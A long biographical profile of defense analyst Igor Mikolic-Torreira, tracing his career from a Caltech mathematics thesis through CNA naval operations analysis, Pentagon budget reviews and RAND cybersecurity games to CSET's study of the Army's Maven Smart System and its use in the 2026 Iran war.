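# Igor Mikolic-Torreira: from naval operations analysis to director of analysis at CSET

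## Mathematics, the Navy and the Pentagon: his career before RAND

Igor Mikolic-Torreira is an American defense analyst. He trained as a mathematician, spent many years advising the US Navy on how to use its ships and aircraft, and then worked on budgets and organization in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. He is now a non-resident senior scholar at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organization at Georgetown University. According to his CSET staff page, *Igor Mikolic-Torreira*, he was the center's first director of analysis and came there from RAND, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the Department of Defense.

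Much of the public record of his early career consists of that page and a fuller profile from his RAND years, Policy Forum's *Igor Mikolic-Torreira*. Such profiles are usually reliable on titles but give little other detail, and neither of these includes any dates. The dates below come from other documents and from the timing of his projects, and several show only that he held a post at a particular time.

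| Organization | Post | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| CNA | Operations analyst and project director | There by 1991 |
| CNA | Director of the Operations Evaluation Group | Undated; before the Pentagon post |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | Special assistant to the director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE) | There by mid-2011, still at the Pentagon in 2013 |
| RAND | Senior fellow; professor at the Pardee RAND Graduate School | There in 2016 |
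| CSET | Director of analysis | There by January 2022, still in post in October 2024 |
| CSET | Non-resident senior scholar | By June 2026 |

The 1991 date is from *The Story of CNA* (Boroughs, 2017), CNA's short history of itself. CSET's team page from January 2022 and an article from October 2024 provide the earlier and later dates for his directorship at CSET. Cara LaPointe now holds that post, according to CSET's *Our Team*.

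### A doctorate in pure mathematics

Mikolič-Torreira earned his doctorate in pure mathematics from the California Institute of Technology. He wrote his thesis, *Norm Constant Holomorphic Functions on Banach Spaces* (1984), under the supervision of Charles R. De Prima. He submitted it on June 9, 1983, and received the degree the following year.

A holomorphic function turns one complex number into another and is so smooth that a power series reproduces it exactly near any point. This smoothness leads to the maximum modulus principle. In the classical form that Timofte (2022) gives, if the size of such a function reaches a maximum anywhere inside a connected open region, the function is constant. An ordinary holomorphic function whose size never changes must therefore be constant.

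Holomorphic functions can also be defined between Banach spaces, whose elements may be lists of numbers, functions or operators (the general form of matrices). Each element has a size, called its norm. Mikolič-Torreira notes in the abstract that these functions share many properties of ordinary holomorphic functions, but the rule about constant size can fail. One example is the function that sends a complex number z, of size less than 1, to the two-by-two matrix with 1 and z on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The usual norm of this matrix is the larger of 1 and |z|, which is always 1. The function is therefore norm constant, even though the matrix changes with z.

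Whether such a function exists depends on how the space measures size. If the size of the same matrix is instead the square root of the sum of its squared entries, it equals √(1 + |z|²), which grows with |z|, so the example no longer works. The thesis is in the area of mathematics that studies how the geometry of a space determines the possible behavior of functions into it.

### Operations analysis at CNA

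At CNA he turned to operations analysis, which uses data and mathematics to advise military commanders on how to use the forces they have. The US Navy began this work in the spring of 1942, when German submarines were sinking ships within sight of the American coast and Philip Morse, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, assembled a handful of civilian scientists to study the problem. Their group became the Operations Evaluation Group (OEG) in 1945. In 1962 the Navy merged it with several newer research groups to form the Center for Naval Analyses, and in 1990 the organization that runs the center became an independent nonprofit, CNA. The center is still the federally funded research center of the Navy and Marine Corps, and OEG is still one of its divisions.

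According to Boroughs, one of the group's first problems was that only 2 percent of attacks on U-boats in the first half of 1942 ended in a kill. American aircraft were dropping depth charges set to explode as deep as 75 feet. But a U-boat dived when its crew saw a plane coming, and the analysts calculated that by the time it reached 75 feet, the aircrew would find it virtually impossible to guess which way it had gone. The Navy stopped attacks on submarines that had been under water for more than 30 seconds, and the physicist William Shockley advised setting the charges to explode at 25 feet.

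The kill rate for aircraft rose fivefold. If it started at 2 percent, it went from about 20 kills per thousand attacks to about 100, with the same planes and explosive. Boroughs does not separate the effect of the new fuse setting from that of the 30-second rule, so the increase reflects both, and perhaps also the crews' growing experience.

Before an aircraft could attack a submarine it had to find one, and here the group's mathematics was more general. CNA still teaches new analysts a wartime equation for the chance of finding a target:

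p = 1 − e^(−SRt/A)

On the standard reading, S is the searcher's speed, R is the width of the strip it can watch, t is the time spent searching and A is the area in which the target may be. Suppose a plane flies at 150 knots, watches a strip 10 nautical miles wide and searches for four hours in an area of 12,000 square nautical miles. It sweeps 150 × 10 × 4 = 6,000 square nautical miles, or half the area. The equation gives a 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 percent, chance of finding the target.

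The chance is 39 percent rather than 50 because the formula describes a searcher who wanders at random and so keeps crossing ground already covered. Another four hours of wandering would raise the chance only to 63 percent. A crew that flew parallel lanes would reach 50 percent in the first four hours, provided the target stayed still and the crew never failed to notice it when they flew past. A good flight plan can therefore add 11 points without another plane or more fuel.

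All of this depends on knowing R, the distance at which a crew actually spots a submarine in given weather and from a given height. The Navy's existing reports were too haphazard to provide it, so Morse asked to send his scientists to the bases to collect the figures themselves. The Navy resisted the idea, but by July 1942 five of them had gone. The organization has kept analysts in the field ever since. By the early 1950s OEG had the structure it still has today: field representatives who rotate through commands at sea and on shore, a home staff that works on longer studies, and scientific analysts attached to the office of the Chief of Naval Operations.

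An analyst who lives alongside a commander may start saying what the commander wants to hear. Jacinto Steinhardt, who directed OEG for 16 years after the war, worried a good deal about this. Phil DePoy, who joined in 1959 and later led CNA, remembers being taught that an analyst everyone spoke well of was not doing the job properly.

### Field assignments and the Operations Evaluation Group

Mikolic-Torreira was this kind of field analyst. Policy Forum lists extended assignments with the Navy's Central Command in Bahrain, Third Fleet in San Diego and Sixth Fleet in Gaeta, Italy. It also lists three deployments with carrier strike groups, each made up of an aircraft carrier, its aircraft and its escort ships. The profile describes the work only as addressing operational and tactical problems for the Navy and Marine Corps.

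The career of Joshua Tallis, a more recent CNA analyst, gives some idea of what such postings involve. According to CNA, he sailed with a carrier strike group in the Arctic and the Mediterranean in 2018, and from 2021 to 2023 he advised the commander of Sixth Fleet, mainly on maritime security and how well allied navies could work together. Analysts also support exercises, for which CNA says they draw up the evaluation framework, collect data on site and later reconstruct what happened.

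One of Mikolic-Torreira's subjects was the airspace above carriers in the Mediterranean, and it led to the best-documented work of his early career. When CNA became independent, its new president, Robert Murray, expected the Navy's budget for analysis to shrink and looked for civilian customers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, was an obvious one. Congress had asked the agency how many commercial flights the country could ultimately handle. Boroughs reports that Mikolic-Torreira began studying airspace across the whole United States in 1991.

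CNA had to find the data and build mathematical models to measure the obstacles to growth. It concluded that air-traffic controllers and airline managers were among them, which was awkward for the client. FAA officials had no experience with such candor. Mikolic-Torreira recalls that David Hurley, the agency's director of traffic management, threw him out of his office more than once.

In his next project he found that the FAA was collecting detailed records of air traffic and then throwing them away unless it needed them to examine a safety incident. He and his colleagues arranged to keep the records and combine them across regions. The data came to 30 or 40 terabytes, too much to send over the networks of the time, so trucks carried the magnetic storage devices to the computers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. "Nobody had tried gluing that together before," he told Boroughs, though this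 is his own recollection in his former employer's history. There is firmer evidence that the work was useful, since the FAA was still ordering analysis from CNA in 2017 and the small support team had by then become a division.

As in 1942, the analysts had a question about how to use an existing system, found they could not answer it from the available records, and had to create the data set before they could do any mathematics.

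He later became director of OEG, the post he held before leaving for the Pentagon. The published biographies contain nothing about what he changed or commissioned there.

### CAPE and the Pentagon reviews

OEG traditionally studied how to fight with the ships and aircraft already in service. Deciding what the country should buy next calls for economics as well as physics. Steinhardt came to regret that OEG had hired its first economist so late, and said in 1962 that an earlier start would have let the group contribute more to decisions about future weapons.

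Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE) is the Pentagon office that works on such decisions for the secretary of defense. It took its present name and form in 2009, but it descends from the systems analysis staff that Robert McNamara built up as secretary in the 1960s. CAPE makes its own estimates of what weapons will cost, because a military service seeking approval for a weapon has an incentive to be optimistic. It also examines the services' spending plans for the next several years and sets out alternatives, such as fewer ships and more aircraft, or a smaller army with newer equipment.

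Mikolic-Torreira was special assistant to the office's director. Christine Fox, who had also come from CNA, was director from 2009 to 2013. Boroughs writes that Fox evaluated exercises at sea for CNA in the 1980s, when the Navy barely tolerated women aboard its ships overnight, and that she represented CNA at the Navy's "Top Gun" aviation school and eventually led OEG. Fox was later acting deputy secretary of defense in 2013 and 2014.

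The first of the large reviews he supported was Robert Gates's efficiencies effort. In 2010 Gates told the military services to find about $100 billion in savings over five years, chiefly from overhead such as headquarters, contractors and duplicated administration. The services could keep most of what they saved and spend it on forces and equipment, so that the department could still pay for modernization when its budget had almost stopped growing. Policy Forum also credits Mikolic-Torreira with work on a "comprehensive review of resources and force structure." This is probably the review that Gates began in the spring of 2011, after President Obama had asked for a further $400 billion in security savings by 2023. If so, its task was harder, because cuts on that scale could not come from overhead alone.

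Automatic cuts in federal spending took effect in March 2013, and within weeks Chuck Hagel, the new defense secretary, ordered the Strategic Choices and Management Review. (This is the official name; both of Mikolic-Torreira's biographies have "Capacity" in place of "Choices.") The review was to establish what the armed forces would look like at several levels of funding. When Hagel presented the findings that July, he described three levels, with cuts of roughly $150 billion, $250 billion and $500 billion over ten years. At the lowest level of funding, the main choice was whether to keep more brigades, ships and squadrons and put off replacing their equipment, or to shrink the force and protect spending on new technology. Mikolic-Torreira was on the integration team, which presumably had to fit the separate strands of the review together.

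In his last assignment at the Pentagon, Mikolic-Torreira supported Michael Donley's review of how the Office of the Secretary of Defense should be organized and which of its offices to merge, move or reduce. Defense Secretary Hagel had announced a 20 percent cut in the budgets of the department's main headquarters, and asked Donley, who had just stepped down as secretary of the Air Force, to conduct the review.

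In all of these he was one member of a large staff, and the secretaries made the decisions. The biographies are more specific about two smaller studies that he led. One assessed the military's operational cyber capabilities, and the other assessed its capacity for human intelligence, which comes from people rather than satellites or intercepted signals. Policy Forum lists four of his awards: CNA's Phil E. DePoy Award for Analytic Excellence, the Navy Superior Civilian Service Award, the Department of Defense Medal for Exceptional Public Service and the Secretary of Defense Medal for Outstanding Public Service. After he moved to RAND, he pursued cyber operations further than any of his other Pentagon subjects.

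## Research at RAND: cybersecurity as a problem of incentives

At RAND, Mikolic-Torreira was a senior fellow and a professor at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, RAND's school of public policy. According to CSET, he led research on military cyber operations, the effects of cyber weapons and the structure of the Army's forces. The two cyber subjects follow on from the assessment of cyber capabilities he had led at the Pentagon. Governments publish little about either subject, and his RAND reports that are easiest to find are about other topics.

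*Army Fires Capabilities for 2025 and Beyond* (Gordon, Mikolic-Torreira and colleagues, 2019) looked for gaps in the Army's field artillery as the service turned from counterinsurgency back to conventional war. It proposed steps for the Army to consider up to about 2030, including better protection for artillery units, more training against major conventional opponents and a look at foreign weapons. Mikolic-Torreira is the second of eight authors.

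His best-documented project at RAND is about civilian cybersecurity. In *A Framework for Exploring Cybersecurity Policy Options*, Mikolic-Torreira, Henry and colleagues (2016) tried to give policymakers a common picture of who has a stake in cybersecurity and where their interests conflict. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation funded the work. As principal investigator, he can take credit for the report's direction, but not for any particular passage, since twelve people wrote it.

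### Two games with the same scenarios

The team drew its material from two day-long sessions of RAND's 360° Discovery Game, a scenario exercise in which players from different sectors work together on a problem rather than compete. The first session was held at RAND's Washington office on August 30, 2015, and the second at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016 (the published text gives both February and April 18 as the date).

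Both games used the same two scenarios, set in 2021. In one, society depends on connected devices that dispense medicine, direct traffic and monitor homes. Some manufacturers have gone bankrupt or dropped old product lines, so some devices no longer get security updates, and criminals use them for spying, extortion and physical harm. In the other, thieves have stolen so much personal data, including a state's driver's license records, that banks can no longer tell whether a customer is genuine, and the answers to each new security question give thieves more data to steal.

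A game day began with an audiovisual presentation of the first scenario. The players then split into six teams, and the organizers gave each team one point of view to argue from:

- making attackers pay for their attacks
- denying attackers any benefit
- protecting society's values, such as civil liberties
- protecting what users gain from being online
- promoting technological innovation
- promoting the economic health of the technology industry

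Many players therefore had to argue against their professional habits. A police official might have to defend civil liberties, and a civil libertarian might have to find ways to strengthen prosecution. The teams worked out who was involved, what each party wanted and what might change its behavior, then presented their solutions to everyone else. In the second round, the players did the same for the other scenario in new teams. Note-takers recorded the discussions without attributing remarks to individuals, and the RAND team looked through the notes for agreement and disagreement.

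| Players | Washington | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 22 | 14 |
| Think tanks, universities and national laboratories | 19 | 7 |
| Technology producers, users and security companies | 8 | 15 |
| Media | 5 | 2 |
| Advocacy organizations | 4 | 5 |
| Finance | 1 | 2 |
| Strategists invited to look for unobvious consequences | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 47 |

The players' roles also differed. In Washington, they advised a newly elected president, and Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, played the White House chief of staff. In Berkeley, they worked for a fictional think tank that hoped to prevent ill-advised government action, and Justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar played its director.

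### Users, developers, exploiters and securers

Mikolic-Torreira and colleagues used the discussions to build a simple model with four groups. Users want value, meaning products that do more, cost less or save time. Developers, who make those products, want to be competitive. Exploiters want to extract value from the system, mostly at users' expense. Securers, such as security companies and privacy advocates, want to make the system harder to attack. An organization can belong to more than one group. If a search company stores its users' data safely but sells it to a buyer who uses it against those users' interests, the buyer is an exploiter, and the team counts the search company as both a developer and an exploiter.

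The team considered some of the relationships between these groups mature. Developers and users trade with each other constantly, and securers and exploiters have long tried to outmaneuver each other. But securers have weak relationships with users and developers, because neither group pays much for what securers produce.

In an invented example, 100,000 households still use a home router whose maker has stopped issuing patches. Patching would cost the maker $200,000 a year, or $2 per household. Without patches, break-ins cost each household an average of $10 a year, or $1 million in total. The maker has already sold the routers and would earn nothing from patching them, so it saves the $200,000. Exploiters know that any flaw they find will stay open. A securer could find a flaw and write a fix, but has no paying customer.

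Most of these households would presumably have paid an extra $2 a year for patches that saved them $10. But the router's box didn't show how long the maker would support it, so they compared speed and price. If the law made the maker pay more than a fifth of the losses, patching would become the cheaper choice for the maker too.

The team says the interests of users, developers and securers have "something of a zero-sum relationship," in which one group gains only what another loses. The router example does not fit this well. If patches prevented all of the break-ins, the maker and the households together would be $800,000 a year better off, and the only conflict would be over who pays the $200,000. But the team adds that the relationship is zero-sum only if nobody puts in more resources, and it lists the idea among those it still has to test.

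### Findings and disagreements

The team's first main finding is that the market has little real demand for security. Users want it, but they want new capabilities more and will not pay extra or give up features to get it. Developers therefore see little competitive advantage in providing it. The team also allows that users may be unwilling to pay because they cannot easily tell a secure product from an insecure one. The two explanations call for different policies, because better information would help buyers who cannot judge security but would do little for those who care more about new capabilities.

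The second is that the costs of a breach fall mainly on users, while the companies that made the product are largely free of liability. Moving some of the cost to those companies would give them a strong reason to take security seriously. This would first require putting a price on cyber risk, deciding how to divide liability among the device maker, the software developer, the seller and the user who accepted the terms, and settling which authorities could enforce the decision. Players in the games often assumed that all this was possible, but none of the groups proposed a workable way to do it.

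Players in both cities wanted stricter treatment for devices that could kill someone, such as medical equipment and self-driving cars, than for a connected toaster. Players in Washington preferred to make the producers of dangerous devices liable, while those in Berkeley favored the kind of certification that regulators require for aircraft electronics.

The Washington players generally gave government a larger role. They argued for designating parts of the network of connected devices as critical infrastructure so the government could impose extra protections, but could not agree which agency had the authority or competence to do it. The Berkeley players judged proposed regulations on their merits and never raised that question. They worried more that official rules would lock in poor solutions, and they blamed much of the insecurity on businesses that profit from customers' data, a subject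 that did not come up in Washington.

In the scenario about stolen identities, the players in the two cities roughly swapped positions. Washington's players wanted private companies to take over identity checks and expected competition to improve them. Berkeley's players wanted regulation, because people have little power against a bank that has lost their data. They proposed that institutions report regularly on the personal data they hold and that victims have a free and simple way to repair the damage. Privacy was a major concern for Washington's players, but Berkeley's players barely mentioned it.

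The team was more skeptical of government than many of its players. It concluded that state-imposed solutions that run against market forces "appear doomed to ineffectiveness in the long term." It reasoned that a government can bind only the developers under its jurisdiction, so their products become less competitive and users switch to foreign ones. This is a fair objection to rules for companies based in a country, but a much weaker one to rules for every product sold there, since foreign makers would have to meet them too.

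### What a game can show about a market

Nobody in either game bought or sold anything, and there were no prices, so the team could not observe how much security a customer would give up for a cheaper camera. The team had also written much of the problem into the scenario, in which makers had designed most devices without security in mind and then abandoned some of them. Given that scenario, it is not surprising that players found too little demand for security.

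The players were also far from typical customers. They were experts from organizations such as Google, the FBI and the American Civil Liberties Union, and many must have already known the argument about weak demand. Mikolic-Torreira and colleagues point out that the National Research Council had discussed in 1991 how markets fail to reward security. The finding is probably right, but the games showed only that informed people in two cities agreed on it, and did not measure what buyers do.

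The comparison between the cities has a similar weakness, because the players, the place and the framing all changed at once and any of them could explain a difference. The team was somewhat surprised that the Berkeley players kept proposing government action in a game designed to encourage alternatives, and suggested that the atmosphere of crisis might be the reason. A simpler explanation is that 14 of the 47 Berkeley players (30 percent) worked for government, compared with 35 percent in Washington.

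The team's findings also appear to have depended heavily on how it read its notes. In one passage it reports that players in both games wanted the government to buy only products that met high security standards, but two pages later it says the idea never came up in Washington.

Games like these are better at finding where a policy would run into trouble. The difficulty of a liability proposal becomes clear when a lawyer, a manufacturer and a privacy advocate have to agree on who is liable. The three unsolved problems of price, liability and jurisdiction are arguably the project's most useful result, and they do not depend on the players being representative.

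Mikolic-Torreira and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits. They called the framework preliminary and "embryonic," said its insights might look obvious, and wanted to test it with other players and scenarios. They also suspected that American values had shaped the discussions, and suggested repeating the exercise in the European Union and Australia.

### Canberra and the "cyber kangaroo"

In December 2016, RAND and the National Security College at the Australian National University held an exercise in Canberra with around 90 participants. *Gaming policy in cyberspace* (Price and Mikolic-Torreira, 2017) describes it as the first use of RAND's method outside the United States.

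Both scenarios were set in 2022. The one about connected devices was similar to the American version, but the harm was more specific. Hackers who hold machinery and restaurant refrigerators to ransom eventually disable pacemakers, and 12 elderly patients die. In the other scenario, which was new, a mining company goes bankrupt after losing repeated bids, and only then discovers that hackers have been reading its internal files. A solar energy firm with excellent defenses traces the theft of its latest design to a foreign military. Better incentives for makers would do little against such an attacker, and one of the exercise's three recommendations was for international agreements. The others were to create and enforce security standards for technology, and to make users more aware of the risks.

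The Canberra exercise was only a partial test of the American results because the organizers had replaced the identity scenario. In its briefing paper, RAND reports that the debate showed a tension between managing risk and complying with set rules. It also cautions that the solutions were not ready to carry out because their side effects still needed study.

One of these proposals still reached the Australian government. The American players had already suggested security labels modeled on nutrition labels, and the Australians proposed a mark on the packaging of secure devices, which they nicknamed the "cyber kangaroo." In October 2017 Dan Tehan, the minister assisting the prime minister on cybersecurity, pointed to draft American legislation on the subject and said, "this is something we might need to look at," according to The Register's *'Cyber kangaroo' ratings for IoT security?* (2017).

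The obvious model for the label was the energy rating on a refrigerator. Chapman (2017) objected in *Obstacles for the cyber kangaroo* that a refrigerator's energy use hardly changes after the sale, while a device that is secure when sold may be insecure a month later, when somebody finds a flaw. Buyers who trust the label might also take less care over updates and passwords.

A label showing the date until which the maker guarantees updates avoids much of the first difficulty because it doesn't judge how secure the device is. It also gives router buyers the information that was missing from the box. BETA (2025), the Australian government's behavioral economics team, tested such labels on almost 6,000 people in an online shopping exercise. A plain-text label with the date made people more likely to choose a device. Participants weren't spending their own money, so the test shows little about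 how much they would pay, but it suggests that some of the weak demand in RAND's model comes from a lack of information, as the RAND team had suspected.

Australia's cyber strategy for 2023 to 2030 includes standards for smart devices and a voluntary labeling scheme, according to Standards Australia. But a voluntary label leaves the buyer with the cost of a breach. The European Union went further in 2024 with its Cyber Resilience Act, which will require makers of connected products sold in the EU to fix security flaws throughout a set support period, wherever the makers are based.

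## Director of analysis at CSET: the team, the Maven study and AI policy

CSET opened in 2019 as part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. It describes its product as "data-driven analysis on the security implications of emerging technologies," written for policymakers. The director of analysis manages much of the staff who write it. According to a Georgetown job posting, senior research analysts report either to the director or to the fellow who leads their line of research.

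Mikolic-Torreira was CSET's first director of analysis, so he had to build the team. CSET credits him with establishing its reputation for "well researched, evidence-driven analysis and clear, concise reports." CSET is praising its own publications here, and the staff page offers no outside evidence.

His successor, Cara LaPointe, has a rather similar background. According to CSET's page *Cara LaPointe*, she spent more than 20 years as a naval officer, earned a joint doctorate in oceanographic and mechanical engineering from MIT and the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, and ran strategic assessment for the Department of the Navy.

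Directors of analysis work largely through other people's reports, and Mikolic-Torreira's CSET page links to only two items, a podcast and a short commentary. His best-documented project there is a study of military software, which Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at CSET, wrote up in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). Probasco thanks him and three others for "substantial contributions." The other three came from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, including Christine Fox, who directed CAPE when he worked there. The report misspells his name as "Mikolic-Torreria," so a search for the correct spelling may miss it.

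### How the Army developed the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is software that uses AI to help US military staff find, choose and process targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up in April 2017 to bring AI into military operations. He put Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, in charge.

The Army at first assigned a military intelligence brigade to the project. But Cukor wanted to connect intelligence more closely with operations, and he found willing partners in the 18th Airborne Corps, which the Army keeps ready to deploy at short notice. General Michael Kurilla championed the idea there, and Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an artilleryman, led the work on a version for artillery.

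In the Corps' version, the software collects images and other data from commercial and military satellites and other sensors. Computer vision algorithms mark images for an intelligence analyst to review. The analyst passes possible targets to the officers who choose among them, the request for permission to strike moves electronically up the chain of command, and the order goes to a firing unit. Analysts then examine the damage and can store their assessments in the same system. Without the software, staff did these steps by hand, and the Army units that coordinate artillery could not easily get satellite images.

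The Corps developed its version through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers practiced the whole sequence. The exercises began with simple simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Development ran in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises. O'Callaghan set goals for each cycle, the companies built something, and the next exercise showed whether it worked. Kurilla judged the project by how efficiently the Corps could process targets and did not hold the developers to a fixed schedule of software features, so they could drop an approach that was failing.

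Company engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises, taught them to use the system and noted what frustrated them. Some went with the Corps on deployments abroad. Once, soldiers noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate as the weather changed. They told the developers, who adjusted it to work better in different conditions.

At least 21 companies took part between 2018 and 2023, and some of the people Probasco's team interviewed put the number as high as 70. The defense contractor ECS Federal recruited them and dropped those that were no longer useful. The program sometimes gave two or more companies the same task to see which did it best. Palantir started as one of ECS's subcontractors and later won its own contract as the main supplier of the user interface and workflow software.

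Much of this was possible because about 70 percent of the money came through an Army research agreement that allowed the program to state goals and change them later. A normal contract would have fixed detailed requirements in advance. Probasco concludes that the project depended on "trilingual" leaders, who understood the technology, military operations and procurement rules, and recommends that the Pentagon train and promote more of them.

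The arrangement also caused trouble. Moving the project toward artillery took money from the intelligence staff who had expected to use it. Some companies started work before they had a contract or finished at a loss. Probasco takes this as evidence that contractors care about more than money. Many of the engineers were clearly proud of their work, but the evidence is weak because a company may reasonably accept a loss on early work to win a very large customer.

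### Twenty people and two thousand

CSET, the Applied Physics Laboratory and the Corps conducted the study under a formal agreement. Between June 2023 and February 2024, the researchers interviewed current and former members of the Corps, officials in the Pentagon's intelligence office and contractors. They also watched a development exercise in June 2023 and checked contract records and press reports. The approach resembles Mikolic-Torreira's fieldwork at CNA.

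The study is best known for reporting that the Corps, with a targeting cell of about 20 staff, matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war. A targeting cell turns information about possible targets into orders to fire. Probasco writes that the Iraq cell is widely regarded as the most efficient in American military history.

Army leaders hoped the software would eventually let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to reject a target as well as decisions to strike. In a cell of 20 working at that rate, each person would have 72 seconds per decision if one person made each decision alone, or 36 seconds if a second person also had to examine every case.

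The comparison with Iraq is hard to interpret. Probasco does not define "performance" or cite a source for the two staff numbers, partly because the system was in operational use and she left out its details. It is unclear whether the Corps matched the Iraq cell in targets per hour, in the time from detection to firing, or in something else. The Iraq cell also worked in a real war, while the Corps' result apparently comes from exercises.

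The count of 20 people also leaves out the company engineers, the developers who retrained the algorithms and the people who ran the satellites and networks. Some of them serve many units at once, so it would be unfair to add them all to one cell, but the true saving must be smaller than 99 percent. The comparison cannot isolate the contribution of AI, because direct access to satellite images and electronic approval would have greatly reduced the staff needed even if people had searched every image themselves.

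The most important omission is accuracy. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites Pentagon data showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. People review what the algorithms mark, so an error rate of roughly 40 percent in identifying objects does not mean that 40 percent of strikes would hit the wrong thing. But a smaller cell has fewer people to do this review, so a fair comparison with Iraq would need the combined error rate of the software and its users.

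Probasco reports that soldiers switched algorithms off when they noticed performance getting worse. She treats this as healthy skepticism, and it probably is, but it protects only against errors that soldiers can see.

The Corps supplied data from the system and let the researchers attend its training events, and the officers who had built the system were among the main interviewees. The study could hardly have happened without this help, but the researchers therefore depended on an organization with a strong interest in the result, which is the danger Jacinto Steinhardt had worried about at OEG. The report covers friction over money, contractors and military culture at some length but has much less on how often the system was wrong.

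When CSET launched the report on August 29, 2024, Probasco moderated a panel with O'Callaghan and Palantir's chief technology officer, and Fox moderated another. CSET (2024) does not list Mikolic-Torreira among the speakers. That October, he and Probasco joined John Amble of the Modern War Institute at West Point for a podcast. They explained what the software offers its users and how the Army might acquire other AI tools in the same way, according to the Modern War Institute's *The Maven Smart System and the Future of Military AI*. The published summary does not distinguish his views from Probasco's.

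### From exercises to the war in Iran

In 2024 Probasco described the system's long-term prospects as unclear, since the Corps' version had no guaranteed funding. The Pentagon settled the question in March 2026, when it made the Maven Smart System a program of record, meaning an established program with its own place in the budget. Probasco commented on the decision for the news site DefenseScoop, as noted in CSET's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026). (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and commanders of all the services.)

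By then the system was in use in the war against Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked on February 28, 2026, striking more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites a Reuters report that the system supported almost all of the roughly 13,500 American strikes.

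The software had changed since the CSET study. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book on Project Maven, said in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the software now used large language models as well as computer vision. She also cautioned that AI might not be the reason the military hit so many targets so quickly.

On the first day, missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. The school stood beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guards base, but satellite images showed that it now had its own entrance and a wall separating it from the base. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that reviewers with old information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared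 recent images with earlier ones, and that it is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison.

Semafor's sources blamed people for the strike, but Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Pentagon investigators found that old intelligence, outdated satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting all contributed. President Trump, who had not read the Pentagon's report, told reporters, "I don't think it was us," according to the Associated Press (2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, so outsiders cannot check these accounts against the full evidence.

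The human and technical explanations can both be true. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but carried it into decisions faster and left fewer chances to verify it. If so, the software could have worked as designed and still made the error more likely. The public evidence does not establish whether this happened at Minab, because it does not show how long reviewers had or what they could see.

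Larry Lewis, who founded CNA's center for autonomy and AI, said in an interview for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them. This matters for the method that the CSET study admired, because developers who sit beside soldiers and return every 90 days will get better at whatever the soldiers and their commanders request. Kurilla had measured the efficiency of targeting. The same method could presumably produce a tool that warns when an image is several years old, if a commander asked for it and the exercises tested it. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes Palantir's new focus on civilian protection, so demand for such features may be growing.

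The war also tested the value of speed. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who had given the keynote address at CSET's launch event and now headed US Central Command, praised AI tools for helping leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react." By July, according to O'Connor, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the military had mostly run out of listed targets, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November. A targeting cell can be efficient without bringing a war closer to its end, and neither the CSET study nor the exercises it described were designed to examine that problem.

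### The National Security Memorandum on AI

Mikolic-Torreira made his clearest public statement on AI policy in October 2024, the same month as the podcast. On October 24, President Biden issued the first National Security Memorandum on AI, which is nearly 40 pages long, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. CSET asked eight of its staff to explain the memorandum, and Mikolic-Torreira answered the first question, about what it meant and did. He identified three aims and listed the means for each.

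| Aim | Means he lists |
|---|---|
| Speed up the development of advanced AI and keep competitors from exploiting American research | Support for researchers outside the big AI companies; safe development of the next supercomputers, partly through the AI Safety Institute; more secure and varied supply chains; government help for companies against foreign espionage |
| Get agencies to adopt advanced AI for national security, within the law and with respect for human rights and democratic values | Reviews of personnel and purchasing rules; a framework for governing AI and managing its risks |
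| Help other countries do the same for their own needs | A stable multinational framework for governing AI that respects rights |

The reviews of personnel and purchasing rules address two problems that the Maven study had described a few months earlier, though Mikolic-Torreira does not make the connection himself. The Corps had needed officers who understood contracts as well as technology, and it had relied on unusually flexible agreements to hire small software companies.

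His answer describes the memorandum without saying whether it was a good policy, whether its means were adequate or which aim should come first when they conflict, as they might if a review to protect human rights delayed a useful tool. Several colleagues gave opinions in the same piece. Colin Shea-Blymyer wrote that the AI Safety Institute lacked the money and staff for its new duties, and Probasco wrote that the process for licensing commercial AI was still too slow. The opening question called for a summary, so his neutrality does not show that he had no opinion.

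President Trump replaced the memorandum on June 5, 2026. The administration's reasons, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), were that the old document had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers. The new memorandum requires agencies to quickly adopt advanced models from several companies and to ensure that no company can disable or alter a system the military depends on without prior approval. It also requires systems to be robust and controllable, and makes commanders accountable for their use.

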